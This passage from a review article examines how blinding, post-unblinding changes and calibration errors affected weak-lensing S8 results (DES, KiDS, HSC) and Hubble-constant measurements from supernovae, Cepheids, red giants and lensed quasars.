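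A companion paper on modelling, with the same title, discloses that the team also decided, after unblinding, to present an analysis with looser data cuts as one of its main results. The main shear analysis discarded small separations, where baryonic feedback could distort the signal, strictly enough to be safe in several cosmological models. The looser cuts were optimised for LambdaCDM alone and kept more of the data. On simulated data, they shifted the result by less than 0.3 sigma, which met the team's existing standard. The looser analysis gave an S8 of 0.772 with an error bar of about 0.018, compared with 0.759 and 0.024 from the stricter cuts.

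The companion paper argues that the looser cuts could have been a reasonable choice before unblinding, and gives transparency as its reason for reporting the timing. The argument is fair for the cuts themselves, because the simulations that justified them contained no real data. It is weaker for the decision to give them prominence, because a team that knows both answers can promote the more precise one, or the one closer to expectation, without changing any code. In this case the new value was both more precise and closer to expectation. The team limited the harm by keeping the original result as a main result as well, so the reader can see the difference of 0.013.

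### Planned updates and small mistakes

Many changes after unblinding are routine, such as recomputing the covariance at the best-fitting cosmology. DES made this change in its Year 3 analysis, and KiDS made it in its last two large analyses. *KiDS-1000 Cosmology* (2020) reports that the update moved S8 by less than 0.1 sigma. For KiDS-Legacy, Wright and colleagues decided before unblinding to leave the update until afterwards, because computing best fits and new covariances for all three catalogues would have taken a lot of computer time.

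A step like this leaves little room for bias if the team has fixed the procedure beforehand. But the six-year DES protocol shows that a team can make the update before unblinding.

Other changes fall between a planned step and a new decision. Hildebrandt and colleagues' history of the KV450 project lists minor changes that the team already wanted to make when it unblinded but had postponed to save time. For example, after refitting a spurious pattern in the measured shapes, the team moved the centre of the prior on the nuisance parameter that scales it from 0.91 to 1.01 and widened the prior from 0.08 to 0.13. The KiDS-1000 team redefined another nuisance parameter so that it could take negative as well as positive values, and reran the affected fits. Neither change looks like a way to steer S8. Readers can be surer of this when a team has written down the new setting before unblinding than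 when it has recorded only an intention to change something.

Teams also found mistakes. Before unblinding, Wright and colleagues had tested whether including smaller angular separations changed their result. The test passed with a shift of 0.3 sigma, but after unblinding they discovered that a typing error had made it use uncalibrated shapes. With the right shapes, the shift fell to 0.15 sigma. The coding error that the DES team found after submitting its six-year paper was also harmless, with an effect of less than 0.02 sigma.

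The changes with a known effect compare as follows.

| Analysis | Change after unblinding | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| KiDS-1000 | Covariance recomputed at the best fit | Less than 0.1 sigma in S8 |
| DES Year 3, cosmic shear | Different lens galaxies for the lensing ratios | 0.3 sigma in S8 |
| DES Year 3, cosmic shear | Looser scale cuts added as a main result | S8 of 0.772 beside 0.759 |
| KiDS-Legacy | Correct shapes used in a test of scale cuts | None on the main result |
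| DES Year 6 | Coding error described but not corrected | Less than 0.02 sigma |

Each of these is small next to the 2 or 3 sigma disagreements over S8, but small changes could add up if they all went the same way. Five changes of 0.2 sigma would add up to a full sigma if each moved S8 upwards, but typically to less than half a sigma if their directions were random. A team that reports the size of each shift but not its sign therefore leaves out useful information.

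### The leak in KiDS-1000

The KiDS method relies on analysts not knowing which catalogue is true, but in KiDS-1000 a calibration step revealed it. Calibration is a likely place for such a leak because it compares the measured shapes with something the blind-setter has not altered. Suppose a team checks its shapes against simulated images that closely imitate the survey. If the galaxies are on average 5% more elongated than the simulated ones in one catalogue, 5% less elongated in another, and equally elongated in the third, the third is probably true.

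The damage from a leak depends on who learned the answer, what that person could still influence, and how many choices remained open. Someone who has finished calibrating the shapes and has no part in the parameter fits can keep the secret from colleagues who are still choosing scale cuts, so the leak need not spoil the result. But if that person also helps choose the cuts, the other two catalogues no longer offer any protection.

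### What the blind cost KiDS-Legacy

The same weakness limited what the KiDS-Legacy team could do to find faults. Early in the blinded analysis, the team's data failed the test for B modes, swirling patterns in galaxy shapes that lensing should not produce. The team required at least a 1% probability that the measured B modes were consistent with zero, and the data fell clearly below that.

KiDS-1000 had shown no significant B modes, so the team first checked whether the larger survey had become precise enough to reveal a signal that had always been there. When it restricted the new data to the area of KiDS-1000, the data still failed the B-mode test. The team then looked for contamination from blurring by the atmosphere and the telescope, constant errors in the shapes, mistakes in the covariance, and biases that depended on galaxy type. It ran these tests tile by tile, across the camera's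 field of view, with parts of the survey left out, and on the survey as a whole. None found the source.

The cause was misalignment between exposures. KiDS takes five exposures of each patch of sky in the filter it uses to measure shapes. The shape-measuring program assumes that they line up perfectly and misjudges the shapes when they do not. The team mapped the largest offset between exposures across the survey and masked every area where it exceeded 0.22 arcseconds, about one pixel. This removed 46.6 square degrees and about 4% of the galaxies, after which the probability rose to 4% and the data passed.

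Deleting data until a test passes is suspect, as it was with lens bin 2 in DES, because a smaller survey has larger errors and passes more easily. The KiDS-Legacy team checked for this by shuffling its masks among the survey's 1,347 tiles, so that they removed similar amounts of sky but no longer followed the misaligned exposures. The B modes remained significant with the shuffled masks. The DES team had no such control, so its case for removing the bin is weaker.

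Blinding was useful when the team chose the mask. Several thresholds would have passed, and the team looked at how each changed a parameter closely related to S8. Thresholds between 0.20 and 0.25 arcseconds lowered its value by up to 0.006 compared with no mask, about a third of the error bar. Analysts could see that masking lowered the value, but they could not tell whether this brought it closer to Planck's, because they did not know which catalogue was true.

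But the blind also prevented a comparison that might have found the fault sooner. Wright and colleagues complain that they could not freely compare the new shapes with those in earlier KiDS catalogues, galaxy by galaxy. A map of the differences could have shown groups of galaxies in particular parts of the sky whose shapes had changed. Correlation functions blur such patterns because they average over the whole survey. The comparison would also have broken the blind, because, averaged over millions of galaxies, the two false catalogues would differ from the old shapes by several percent, while the true one would differ only by whatever the new software had changed.

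Wright and colleagues do not say how much time they lost to this. They offer the complaint as advice to future surveys, and it need not be an argument against blinding shapes altogether. The blind-setter could apply each secret alteration to both the old catalogue and the new one. The analysts would then compare the two under the same alteration, and any remaining difference would come from the data or the software. They would have to promise not to use the unaltered old catalogue, as they already did.

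DECADE, by contrast, left its galaxy shapes unblinded because its mixed collection of images could contain unexpected faults, which Anbajagane and colleagues wanted to be free to investigate. They shifted only the data vector, using secret values of sigma8 between 0.714 and 0.954 and of w between −1.5 and −0.5. Anyone on the team could have measured the true correlation functions from the catalogue and compared them with those of DES. Anbajagane and colleagues considered an accidental unblinding unlikely because the team was small and its catalogue tests showed nothing directly connected to the cosmology. Their choice is reasonable for an unusual data set, but it depends more on self-control than the KiDS method does.

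### The recalibrated DES supernovae

The largest change to a blinded DES result came in its supernova analysis. In January 2024, the DES supernova team published distances from its full five years of observations, covering about 1,600 supernovae from DES and 200 nearby ones from older surveys. The team had hidden the cosmological parameters until the analysis was complete. When cosmologists later combined these distances with the CMB and with DESI's measurements of the expansion history, they found a 4.2 sigma preference for time-varying dark energy over a cosmological constant.

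The measurement compares nearby supernovae with distant ones, so it depends on putting the brightnesses from different telescopes on a common scale. George Efstathiou, a cosmologist at Cambridge, argued in 2024 that the brightness offset between nearby and distant supernovae in the DES sample differed by about 0.04 magnitudes from the offset in an older compilation. That is 4% in brightness, or 2% in distance, and he showed that an error of this size could account for much of the evidence.

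In late 2025 the DES team published a recalibration that used new observations of white dwarfs, stars whose brightness astronomers can predict well, to calibrate the surveys against each other. The team also retrained the model that converts a supernova's changing brightness into a distance, and corrected a numerical approximation in how it handled the host galaxies' colours. For a flat universe with a cosmological constant, the supernovae alone now gave an Omega_m of 0.330 instead of 0.352, a shift of more than one error bar. The evidence for changing dark energy fell from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma. If dark energy were constant, a deviation of at least 4.2 sigma would occur by chance about once in 37,000 trials, and one of at least 3.2 sigma about once in 730.

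The original blind kept analysts from steering towards an expected answer, but it could not reveal an error in the brightness scale, because such an error shifts the true and hidden parameters by the same amount. Only a better calibration or a comparison with independent data can reveal it. By the time the team recalibrated, everyone knew that the first result had been surprising and which direction of change would make it less so. The credibility of the reduced evidence therefore depends on the quality of the new calibration data, which readers can judge because the team published the old and new values together and listed what had changed.

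### What a disclosure should contain

The surveys' experience suggests that a team should publish the result with and without the change, as Conley and colleagues advised, along with the reason and date. Readers can then see both the direction and the size of the shift. "S8 changed from 0.759 to 0.766" is more informative than "S8 changed by 0.3 sigma", and much more informative than a statement that the change was not significant.

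The reason given for a change after unblinding should include what led the team to look for a problem. A mismatch between clustering and lensing is a better motive for replacing a lens sample than an S8 that seemed too low, and readers can assess it by looking at the failed test. If the team never found the cause, as with the redMaGiC galaxies, they should disclose that, because a later analysis may find that the discarded data were sound.

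Dates let a reader reconstruct what the team knew when it made each choice. A paper could give the day of unblinding, the day someone first noticed the problem and the day the team settled on its response. If a rival survey published its S8 between the first and last of these, a reader should know. For a planned change such as an updated covariance, the relevant date is when the team wrote down the recipe. For a leak, the relevant facts are the date when someone first learned the answer and the choices still open that day.

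## What blinding settled in the dispute over S8

For more than a decade, lensing surveys have tended to find less clumping in the late universe than LambdaCDM predicts from the CMB. Among earlier cosmic shear results, Wright and colleagues name only one above the Planck value, the 2016 result from the Deep Lens Survey, and it was only very slightly higher. Most teams have put the gap between 1.5 and 3 sigma, which is large enough to take seriously but not conclusive. A modest bias could create a gap of that size or hide a larger one, so it matters that the main surveys blinded their analyses.

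### The results side by side

The table gives each team's published S8 and its distance from two CMB values. The first is Planck's 2018 value, 0.832 ± 0.013. The second is 0.836 (+0.012/−0.013), which Abbott and colleagues obtained by combining Planck with newer data from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope and the South Pole Telescope. Each distance is the difference in S8 divided by the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, using the survey's upper error and the CMB's lower one because the survey values are below the CMB values.

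| Blinded analysis | Data | S8 | Sigma below Planck 2018 | Sigma below combined CMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KiDS-450 (2016) | Cosmic shear | 0.745 ± 0.039 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| DES Year 1 (2017) | 3x2pt | 0.773 +0.026 −0.020 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| KiDS-1000 (2020) | Cosmic shear | 0.759 +0.024 −0.021 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| DES Year 3 (2021) | 3x2pt | 0.776 ± 0.017 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| HSC Year 3 (2023) | Cosmic shear | 0.769 +0.031 −0.034 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
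| KiDS-Legacy (2025) | Cosmic shear | 0.815 +0.016 −0.021 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| DES Year 6 (2026) | 3x2pt | 0.789 ± 0.012 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

These distances are approximate because they assume normally distributed errors. Abbott and colleagues compared the full distributions and put DES Year 6 at 2.6 sigma from the combined CMB instead of 2.7. The HSC row uses the result from correlation functions, while the team that worked with power spectra found 0.776. For DES Year 1, the table uses the value published in 2017. Abbott and colleagues list 0.747 for the same data, which differs by an error bar and probably comes from a later reanalysis. That value would put DES Year 1 about 3 sigma below the combined CMB.

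The CMB prediction has changed too. In their February 2026 review, *Status of the S8 Tension*, Pantos and Perivolaropoulos trace the dispute to Planck's 2015 value of 0.851 ± 0.024. KiDS-450 was 2.3 sigma below that. The review puts the tension for DES Year 6 at 2.4 to 2.7 sigma, and the ends of that range match the two CMB values in the table.

### Why the same gap is 2.6 sigma and 1.8 sigma

Abbott and colleagues report that DES Year 6 differs from the combined CMB by 2.6 sigma in S8 alone, 2.2 sigma in S8 and Omega_m together, and 1.8 sigma in the full set of parameters.

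Two measurements of one number differ by at least 2.6 sigma by chance about 0.9% of the time. If the comparison covers several numbers, the experiments can disagree in more ways, so the same gap is less surprising. Suppose that S8 differs by 2.6 sigma and every other parameter agrees perfectly. The squared distance between the two results is 2.6², or 6.76, however many parameters the comparison includes. But the average squared distance produced by chance grows by 1 with each parameter. The probability of a value of at least 6.76 is 3.4% (2.1 sigma) with two parameters, 8% (1.8 sigma) with three and 34% (0.9 sigma) with six.

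DES's figure for the full parameter space also corresponds to a probability of 8%, so the comparison behaves as if it involved about three parameters. This fits the data, since the 3x2pt analysis constrains S8, Omega_m and, loosely, the density of ordinary matter, but hardly any of the other parameters.

The appropriate figure depends on the question. For the specific claim that lensing surveys find a low S8, 2.6 sigma is fair, because cosmologists had been arguing about S8 for years before DES finished, so nobody picked it out after seeing where the new data disagreed most. Abbott and colleagues point out, however, that S8 lies close to the direction in which their data are most precise, so a disagreement will look more significant there. When they replaced the exponent 0.5 in the definition of S8 with 0.617, which suits their data best, the distance was 2.5 sigma. The 1.8 sigma figure applies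 to the broader question of whether one LambdaCDM universe could have produced both data sets. DES required less than 3 sigma on that measure before it would combine its data with the CMB.

The difference in the full parameter space also depends on which data are compared. DES Year 6 differs from Planck alone by only 1.0 sigma, compared with 1.5 for Year 3. If DES adds its supernovae, galaxy clusters and baryon acoustic oscillations to the 3x2pt data, the difference from the combined CMB rises to 2.8 sigma. Abbott and colleagues could not trace that increase to any one of these measurements.

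In DES Year 6, cosmic shear gives an S8 of 0.783 and clustering with galaxy-galaxy lensing gives 0.743, but the three together give 0.789, which is higher than either. The two separate fits give different values for many other parameters. A joint fit has to use a single value for each, and this can move S8 outside the range between the two separate results. Abbott and colleagues see no reason to expect the combined value to lie between them.

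### Could expectations have produced a low S8?

Analysts who steered their results towards the expected S8 of 0.83 would raise S8 and shrink the gap between lensing and the CMB. If this bias had affected the surveys despite blinding, the true S8 would be even lower than the published values and the tension larger. So a wish to agree with the CMB can't explain a run of results below the CMB value.

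This argument holds without blinding, but it addresses only one of two possible prejudices. After KiDS-450, a low S8 was the expected result for a lensing survey, and a tension with the standard model attracts more attention than another confirmation. An analyst could have been drawn towards 0.76 as easily as towards 0.83. KiDS-1000 and the DES Year 3 cosmic shear analysis both reported an S8 of 0.759, which would look suspicious if the DES team had been able to see the value during the analysis. Because the DES blind hid it, the match is much more likely to be a coincidence or the effect of something the two analyses shared.

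The blinds were imperfect, as the three low versions in KV450 showed. The later results are better evidence because they differed from the teams' earlier ones, and a team that had steered towards its previous result would have stayed close to it. The S8 value in KiDS-Legacy was 0.056 higher than in KiDS-1000, and Wright and colleagues write that the size of the change surprised them.

The blind in the galaxy shapes only partly protects against any preference the KiDS team might by then have had for agreement with Planck. A new redshift calibration moves S8 in the same direction in all three catalogues, and analysts can see that direction. But one of the team's choices counts against such a preference. It calibrated its redshifts with a new set of simulated images. The older simulations from KiDS-1000 would have raised S8 by about 0.015, making it almost equal to the CMB value. The team rejected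 them because they were less realistic and did not extend as far as its farthest galaxies.

Steering is therefore an unlikely explanation for either the low values or the recent high one. Other explanations were always possible. The seven low results come from only three surveys, so they are weaker evidence against chance than seven independent results would be. KiDS-450 is part of KiDS-1000, which is part of KiDS-Legacy, and the DES data sets are nested in the same way. If each result were equally likely to fall above or below the CMB value, seven independent results would all fall below it once in 128 trials, while three would do so once in eight.

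### What the surveys have in common

Averaging the latest result from each survey, with more weight for smaller errors, gives an S8 of 0.795 ± 0.010. That is 2.6 sigma below the combined CMB value, about the same gap as for DES alone. The average assumes that the three surveys' errors are independent, but they are related in several ways.

Wright and colleagues note that KiDS overlaps slightly with DES on the sky and more with HSC, so a chance excess or shortage of matter in a shared region affects both surveys. DES, HSC and KiDS have also all calibrated their galaxy distances partly with galaxies from the COSMOS field, a patch of about two square degrees that many telescopes have studied in detail. If the redshifts assigned to some type of galaxy there are wrong, the error can carry over to all three surveys.

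The surveys also share theory. To predict how strongly matter clumps at small separations, teams use formulas fitted to computer simulations. The DES Year 3 and first-year HSC cosmic shear analyses used one called Halofit. KiDS-Legacy used a newer formula, which Wright and colleagues say is accurate to about 2.5%, twice as good as Halofit. The DES and HSC predictions therefore shared Halofit's errors, which blinding did not affect.

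Suppose shared errors of this kind had lowered all three results by 0.02. Correcting them would raise the average to 0.815 and reduce the discrepancy with the CMB from 2.6 sigma to 1.3. None of the blinds could have revealed these errors, because a shared error affects the true and false versions of the data in the same way.

Every comparison in the table also uses the same CMB value. If Planck's S8 were too high by one error bar, all seven gaps would be too large by 0.013, and the surveys' agreement would appear to confirm the tension. A different kind of measurement gives some support to the higher value. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos cite a 2026 analysis of how matter bends the light of the CMB, which used maps from Planck and the two ground-based telescopes. With DESI's distances added, it gave an S8 of 0.828 ± 0.012. It measures matter between us and the CMB, mostly at greater distances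 than galaxy surveys reach.

### How KiDS moved into agreement with Planck

The S8 from KiDS-Legacy is within 1 sigma of Planck's, unlike the S8 from earlier KiDS data. Before unblinding, Wright and colleagues had to decide whether a large difference from the earlier KiDS results would be acceptable, and they decided it would. After unblinding, they investigated why the results differed and did not change the analysis afterward.

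They started from a 2023 version of KiDS-1000 with improved shape measurements. They applied the changes in the new analysis step by step and recorded the distance from Planck after each. They measured this distance using S8 with an exponent of 0.58, the version that the new data determine best.

| Step | Distance from Planck (sigma) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| KiDS-1000 with improved shapes | 2.93 | |
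| New method and simulations for redshift calibration | 2.08 | −0.85 |
| New redshift bins and a larger calibration sample | 1.61 | −0.47 |
| New image processing and masks, same sky | 1.17 | −0.44 |
| Sixth redshift bin and new alignment model | 1.40 | +0.23 |
| Sky outside the KiDS-1000 area | 0.73 | −0.67 |

The two redshift steps account for 1.32 of the total 2.2 sigma, or 60%. The new area of sky accounts for 0.67, which Wright and colleagues attribute to chance, since different patches of the universe contain slightly different amounts of structure. Better images and masks contribute 0.44. The change in modelling moved the result the other way, mostly because it reduced the error bars, which made the remaining gap larger in sigma. These figures depend on the order of the steps, because a distance in sigma changes with both the value and its error.

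The KiDS-Legacy calibration sample contained 2.4 to 5 times as many galaxies with measured spectra as the KiDS-1000 sample. The method also improved, and both changes altered the average distance assigned to each bin. When the team substituted the older simulations in KiDS-Legacy, no bin's mean redshift changed by more than 0.016, but four bins changed in the same direction, and the result shifted by up to 1.25 sigma.

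There were already signs of trouble in KiDS-1000, where removing one redshift bin could shift the result by up to 1.8 sigma. The largest such shift in KiDS-Legacy is 0.24 sigma. The KiDS-1000 team blinded its analysis, but its successors now regard the result as less reliable, largely because of redshifts. Blinding kept the team from choosing a calibration because of the S8 it produced, as intended, but the best calibration available in 2020 was still not good enough.

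The new calibration has passed an independent check. When the team estimated the redshifts from galaxy clustering instead, S8 hardly changed, though its error grew by about a quarter. The KiDS-Legacy value of S8 also depends somewhat on the statistic used to summarise the galaxy shapes. It is 0.815 from the main statistic, 0.799 from another and 0.825 from ordinary correlation functions. Most of this spread arises because the definition of S8 fixes the exponent at 0.5. With the exponent that suits each statistic, the three values lie between 0.813 and 0.821.

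### Two reanalyses of finished data

By 2023, the DES and KiDS teams had both unblinded their data, and they analysed them together. *DES Y3 + KiDS-1000* (2023) compared the two teams' analysis choices on simulated surveys and built a common pipeline from those that performed best. It reviewed the models for intrinsic alignment, baryonic feedback and small-scale clumping, the priors, and the fitting programs. The joint S8 from cosmic shear was 0.790 (+0.018/−0.014), which agreed with Planck to within 1.7 sigma.

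In separate analyses, the two teams had each published an S8 of 0.759. Averaging those results would have given 0.759 again, with a smaller error and therefore a larger tension. The joint analysis used almost the same galaxies but produced a value 0.031 higher, so the change must come mostly from the pipeline. For the statistic that KiDS uses, the joint study recommended discarding separations below 2 arcminutes, whereas KiDS-1000 had included separations down to 0.5. Wright and colleagues report that this cut alone moved the S8 of KiDS-1000 by 0.8 sigma.

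*The cosmological analysis of DES 3×2pt data from the Effective Field Theory* (D'Amico, Refregier and colleagues, 2025) went further with the DES Year 3 data by replacing the model that predicts the data vector. DES describes how matter clumps with a formula fitted to simulations. Effective field theory instead calculates the clumping on large scales from the equations of gravity, and represents the unknown effects of smaller scales, including those of gas, with free parameters that the fit determines. The theory works only down to separations of roughly 33 million light years, so the team chose which data to keep based on the theory's estimated error. The team tested the pipeline on the average of 18 simulated DES surveys and then fitted 382 data points.

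D'Amico and colleagues found an S8 of 0.833 ± 0.032 from the same data for which DES had published 0.776 ± 0.017. They attribute the difference of 0.057 to their changes to the model, the scale cuts and the priors. That difference is larger than the 0.047 between the newest DES result, from Year 6, and the combined CMB.

The new error is almost twice the old one, so the result is also compatible with DES Year 6, from which it differs by 1.3 sigma. Two analyses that use different parts of the same data will also differ somewhat by chance. If the less precise analysis used only a subset of the information in the other, the typical difference would be the square root of 0.032² − 0.017², or 0.027. The actual difference is about twice that. This is only a rough guide, because the two analyses kept different ranges of separation and D'Amico and colleagues also fixed two parameters that DES had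 left free. They used values from nuclear physics and Planck to fix the density of ordinary matter and the spectral tilt, which describes how the early unevenness varied with scale.

The agreement with the CMB is also weaker across the full set of parameters than in S8 alone. D'Amico and colleagues found an Omega_m of 0.272, compared with 0.339 in the DES analysis, and a Hubble constant of 77.3 ± 4.9, compared with about 67 from Planck. Their S8 and Omega_m together imply a sigma8 of about 0.87, much higher than the 0.73 from DES. Across all the parameters, they report a difference of 1.5 to 2 sigma from Planck. DES Year 6 has the opposite pattern, with a clear gap from the CMB in S8 and a smaller one overall.

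The Year 3 result and the Planck value were both public when D'Amico and colleagues began. They validated their pipeline on simulations before applying it to the real data, which reduces the room to steer the result. But they also followed DES in dropping the two most distant bins of lens galaxies, a decision DES had made after unblinding. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that the modelling affects S8 than that S8 is 0.833. DES had frozen a defensible set of choices without knowing the result, and another defensible set gave a very different number.

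DES's own checks would not have found this. None of the Year 6 variations described earlier, which Abbott and colleagues tested, moved S8 by more than about 0.7 sigma, or 0.008. S8 stayed at 0.789 when they modeled the lens galaxies in more detail and included smaller separations. But tests like these usually change one choice at a time, whereas D'Amico and colleagues changed several at once. An effective-field-theory analysis of the Year 6 data, which have smaller errors, would better test how much the result depends on the model.

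### Explanations and their size

Cosmologists have offered four main explanations for a low S8: calibration errors, gas that galaxies have expelled, the alignment of galaxies with one another, and new physics. Each can be judged by how much of the 0.047 gap between DES Year 6 and the CMB it could explain.

Pantos and Perivolaropoulos favour calibration and other survey-specific errors as the explanation, though they do not exclude new physics. They base this largely on the contrast between DES Year 6, which lies 2.6 sigma from the CMB value, and KiDS-Legacy, which lies within 1 sigma of it. They call this contrast a "striking bifurcation". But the two surveys' S8 values, 0.789 and 0.815, differ by only about 1.1 sigma. Both could easily be measurements of the same universe, with an S8 of about 0.80, so the contrast is no evidence that either survey has made a mistake.

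A calibration error in the shapes would also have to be large, about 6%, to close the gap, because it changes S8 by about the same percentage. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos put the uncertainty of the DES Year 6 shape calibration below 0.5%. Redshift errors are harder to rule out. If the effect of the older simulations on KiDS-Legacy scales in proportion, closing the DES gap would require an error of about 0.05 in the mean redshift of most bins. That would be surprising today, but KV450's mean redshifts moved by 0.04 to 0.09 when its team changed the calibration sample. DES has also had unexplained problems with the distances of its lens galaxies.

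A second group of cosmologists suspects that the models are wrong at small scales, an idea Wright and colleagues credit to Yoon and Jee and, separately, to Amon, Efstathiou and Preston. If baryonic feedback is stronger than the models assume, matter is smoother at small separations, and analyses using those models will report too low an S8. The CMB prediction could then be correct on large scales.

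KiDS-Legacy gives this idea little support. Its best fit is at the weakest feedback the analysis allows. The data alone do not constrain the strength of feedback, so the team also fixed the cosmology to Planck's and asked how much feedback was then needed to fit the measurements. Strong feedback was unnecessary, though the 95% upper limit still allowed about 70% of the range. The result also depends on the redshift calibration, since the team would have needed more feedback to match Planck with the lower S8 of KiDS-1000. The DES Year 6 scale cuts remove most of the separations where gas matters, but in their paper on cosmic shear alone, Abbott and colleagues still find that the choice of model for feedback or intrinsic alignment can shift S8 by up to 1 sigma.

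The same paper gives the clearest measure of how much the choice of intrinsic alignment model affects S8. With a simple model, in which galaxies align in proportion to the surrounding gravitational pull, S8 is 0.798, which is 2.0 sigma from the CMB value. With a more flexible model, in which that pull also sets galaxies spinning, S8 is 0.783, or 2.3 sigma from the CMB value. The extra freedom doesn't improve the fit enough to justify the more flexible model. In KiDS-Legacy, switching between four alignment models changes S8 by at most about half a sigma. Alignment could therefore account for perhaps a third of the DES gap, and something else would have to account for the rest.

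New physics would have to slow the growth of structure without spoiling the fit to the CMB. Pantos and Perivolaropoulos list proposals that include changes to the law of gravity (Boiza and colleagues, Terasawa and colleagues), decaying dark matter (Tanimura and colleagues) and energy exchange between dark matter and dark energy (Sabogal and colleagues). Such an effect should appear in every survey of the same era, but galaxy cluster counts don't show it consistently. Counts from the eROSITA X-ray telescope favour a high S8, while those from the South Pole Telescope favour a low one. Measurements of matter from the bending of CMB light match the standard prediction, so any slowdown would have to come late or act mainly on smaller scales.

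Letting dark energy's w differ from −1 reduces the gap in S8 between DES Year 6 and the CMB to 1.0 sigma, but not for a convincing reason. The CMB alone then constrains w only weakly, to around −1.24, which lowers its prediction for S8 to 0.812 and widens the error. Abbott and colleagues found that letting w vary did not improve the fit to the DES data. When they added supernovae and DESI's distances to the lensing and the CMB, they got w = −0.981 ± 0.022, which rules out the −1.24 that had reduced the gap.

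More lensing data will help distinguish between these explanations, and Wright and colleagues expected the European satellite Euclid to deliver its first cosmological results in 2026. But the uncertainty in the CMB value limits how significant the tension can become. If a future survey measured S8 as exactly 0.789 with no error, it would be only 3.6 sigma from today's CMB value.

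## What blinding settled in the dispute over the Hubble constant

Measurements of the Hubble constant disagree by too much to blame on chance. Planck's data give an H0 of 67.4 ± 0.5 km/s per megaparsec if LambdaCDM holds, while most astronomers who measure the expansion in the nearby universe find about 73. The latest community combination, *The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025), merges many of the nearby measurements into one value, 73.50 ± 0.81, which is 9%, or 6.4 sigma, above Planck's. Blinding can rule out only one of the possible explanations, that analysts steered a result towards a value they expected.

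H0 is the speed at which distant galaxies recede divided by their distance. Redshifts give the speed easily, but the distance is hard to measure. Most teams use a distance ladder. Geometry gives the distance to a few nearby galaxies. Cepheids, stars that pulse at a rate related to their brightness, extend the scale to galaxies where a Type Ia supernova has exploded, and those supernovae calibrate hundreds more farther away. The SH0ES team, led by Adam Riess, used this method to obtain 73.8 ± 2.4 km/s/Mpc in 2011 and 74.03 ± 1.42 in 2019. Each step requires choices, such as which Cepheids to reject as outliers and which supernovae to keep, and an error in one step affects every later step.

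### A blind reanalysis of the supernova ladder

Zhang, Childress and colleagues reanalysed the data behind the 2011 SH0ES result in *A blinded determination of H0 from low-redshift Type Ia supernovae* (2017). They describe their work as the first blinded determination of H0 from supernovae, which implies that the 2011 and 2016 SH0ES results were not blind. The data consisted of 570 Cepheids in nine galaxies, eight supernovae in eight of those galaxies, and 280 more distant supernovae.

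The fit expressed H0 on a logarithmic scale, as 𝓗 = 5 log₁₀ H0 − 25. The program added a secret random number to 𝓗 and another to the brightness of every supernova. The second offset was necessary because the distant supernovae fix the difference between M_B, the intrinsic brightness of a supernova, and 𝓗. This difference was −3.245 in the final fit, so anyone who saw the unblinded M_B of −18.943 could have calculated that 𝓗 was −15.698 and H0 was 72.5.

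Zhang and colleagues left other parameters visible, such as the slope of the relation between a Cepheid's period and its brightness, because nobody had a strong expectation about them. They kept H0 hidden through the first stage of refereeing, so the referee had to judge the method without knowing the result. In KiDS-Legacy, only the internal reviewers did their review without knowing the result.

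The team fitted the data in 108 ways, combining 18 treatments of the Cepheids with six sets of supernova cuts. Calibrating the Cepheids with only the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, gave an average H0 of 66.8, while using only 13 Cepheids in the Milky Way gave 78.9. An analyst who could see these numbers could have found a fit to support either side of the dispute, though few would defend using a single nearby galaxy when three were available. The fits that used all three gave averages between 71.7 and 73.1, and the team included this spread in its error.

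Zhang and colleagues obtained 72.5 ± 3.1, with a further systematic error of 0.77. This is lower than the 2011 SH0ES value because they used a newer distance to one of the nearby galaxies. With the old distance, they obtained 73.8, exactly the SH0ES value, which is good evidence that the 2011 team had not steered its central value upwards. But the total error grew from 3.3% to 4.4%, mainly because Zhang and colleagues tracked how the errors of different supernovae are correlated. With the larger error, the data disagreed with Planck by only about 1.5 sigma.

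The reanalysis took the Cepheid brightnesses from the SH0ES team. Other stars can blend with a Cepheid in the image and make it look brighter, so the team had to correct for this, and blinding the reanalysis would not have caught a mistake in that correction. The 2011 data were also a trial run for the larger SH0ES data set of 2016, which had more supernovae and a total error of 2.4%.

### Replacing the Cepheids

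Measuring the same distances with different stars also tests the Cepheids. The Chicago-Carnegie Hubble Program, led by Wendy Freedman, uses red giants, which all reach nearly the same maximum brightness, and a class of carbon-rich stars with a nearly constant infrared brightness. *Status Report on the Chicago-Carnegie Hubble Program (CCHP)* (2024) gives an H0 of 70.39 from red giants observed with the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes. The three error terms combine to about 1.9, so the value is 1.5 sigma above Planck's and 1.5 sigma below the community combination. *The Chicago-Carnegie Hubble Program* (2024) gives 67.80 ± 2.17, with a systematic error of 1.64, from the carbon-rich stars.

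The distances themselves look sound. *The Chicago Carnegie Hubble Program* (2025), a paper on red giants, compares the program's new Webb distances with its earlier Hubble ones. The weighted average difference is 0.002 magnitudes, or 0.1% in distance, and the scatter is about what would be expected from the quoted errors.

The program's distances also agree with the SH0ES Cepheid distances to just over 1% on average, a difference that changes H0 by only about 0.7. The red-giant value is 3.1 below the community combination, so most of that gap must arise later in the ladder, probably from the choice of supernovae that calibrate it and the way each team converts a supernova's changing light into a brightness.

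Few supernovae have exploded close enough to serve as calibrators, so this choice matters. The carbon-star value of 67.80 is based on eight of them, and adding three more raised it to 68.75. If supernovae still differ by 0.12 magnitudes after all corrections, averaging eight leaves an uncertainty of 2% in distance, or 1.3 in H0.

A secret offset on H0 would not fully protect the choice of calibrators, because an analyst who suspected that the hidden value was low could still see that the longer list raises it. A team can avoid the problem by choosing calibrators for the quality of their data and settling the list before fitting H0.

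### H0 from delayed light

A third method needs no ladder. When a massive galaxy lies almost exactly in front of a quasar, a very bright and distant galactic nucleus, its gravity can split the quasar into several images. The light of each image takes a different path, so when the quasar flickers, the images flicker at different times. The delay between two images is

Δt = (D_Δt / c) · Δτ

Here c is the speed of light and Δτ describes the difference between the two paths, which astronomers calculate from a model of the lens galaxy's mass. D_Δt combines the distances to the lens, to the quasar and between the two, and is inversely proportional to H0. If a model predicts a delay of 100 days for an H0 of 70 and the team measures 96 days, H0 is 70 × 100/96, or 72.9.

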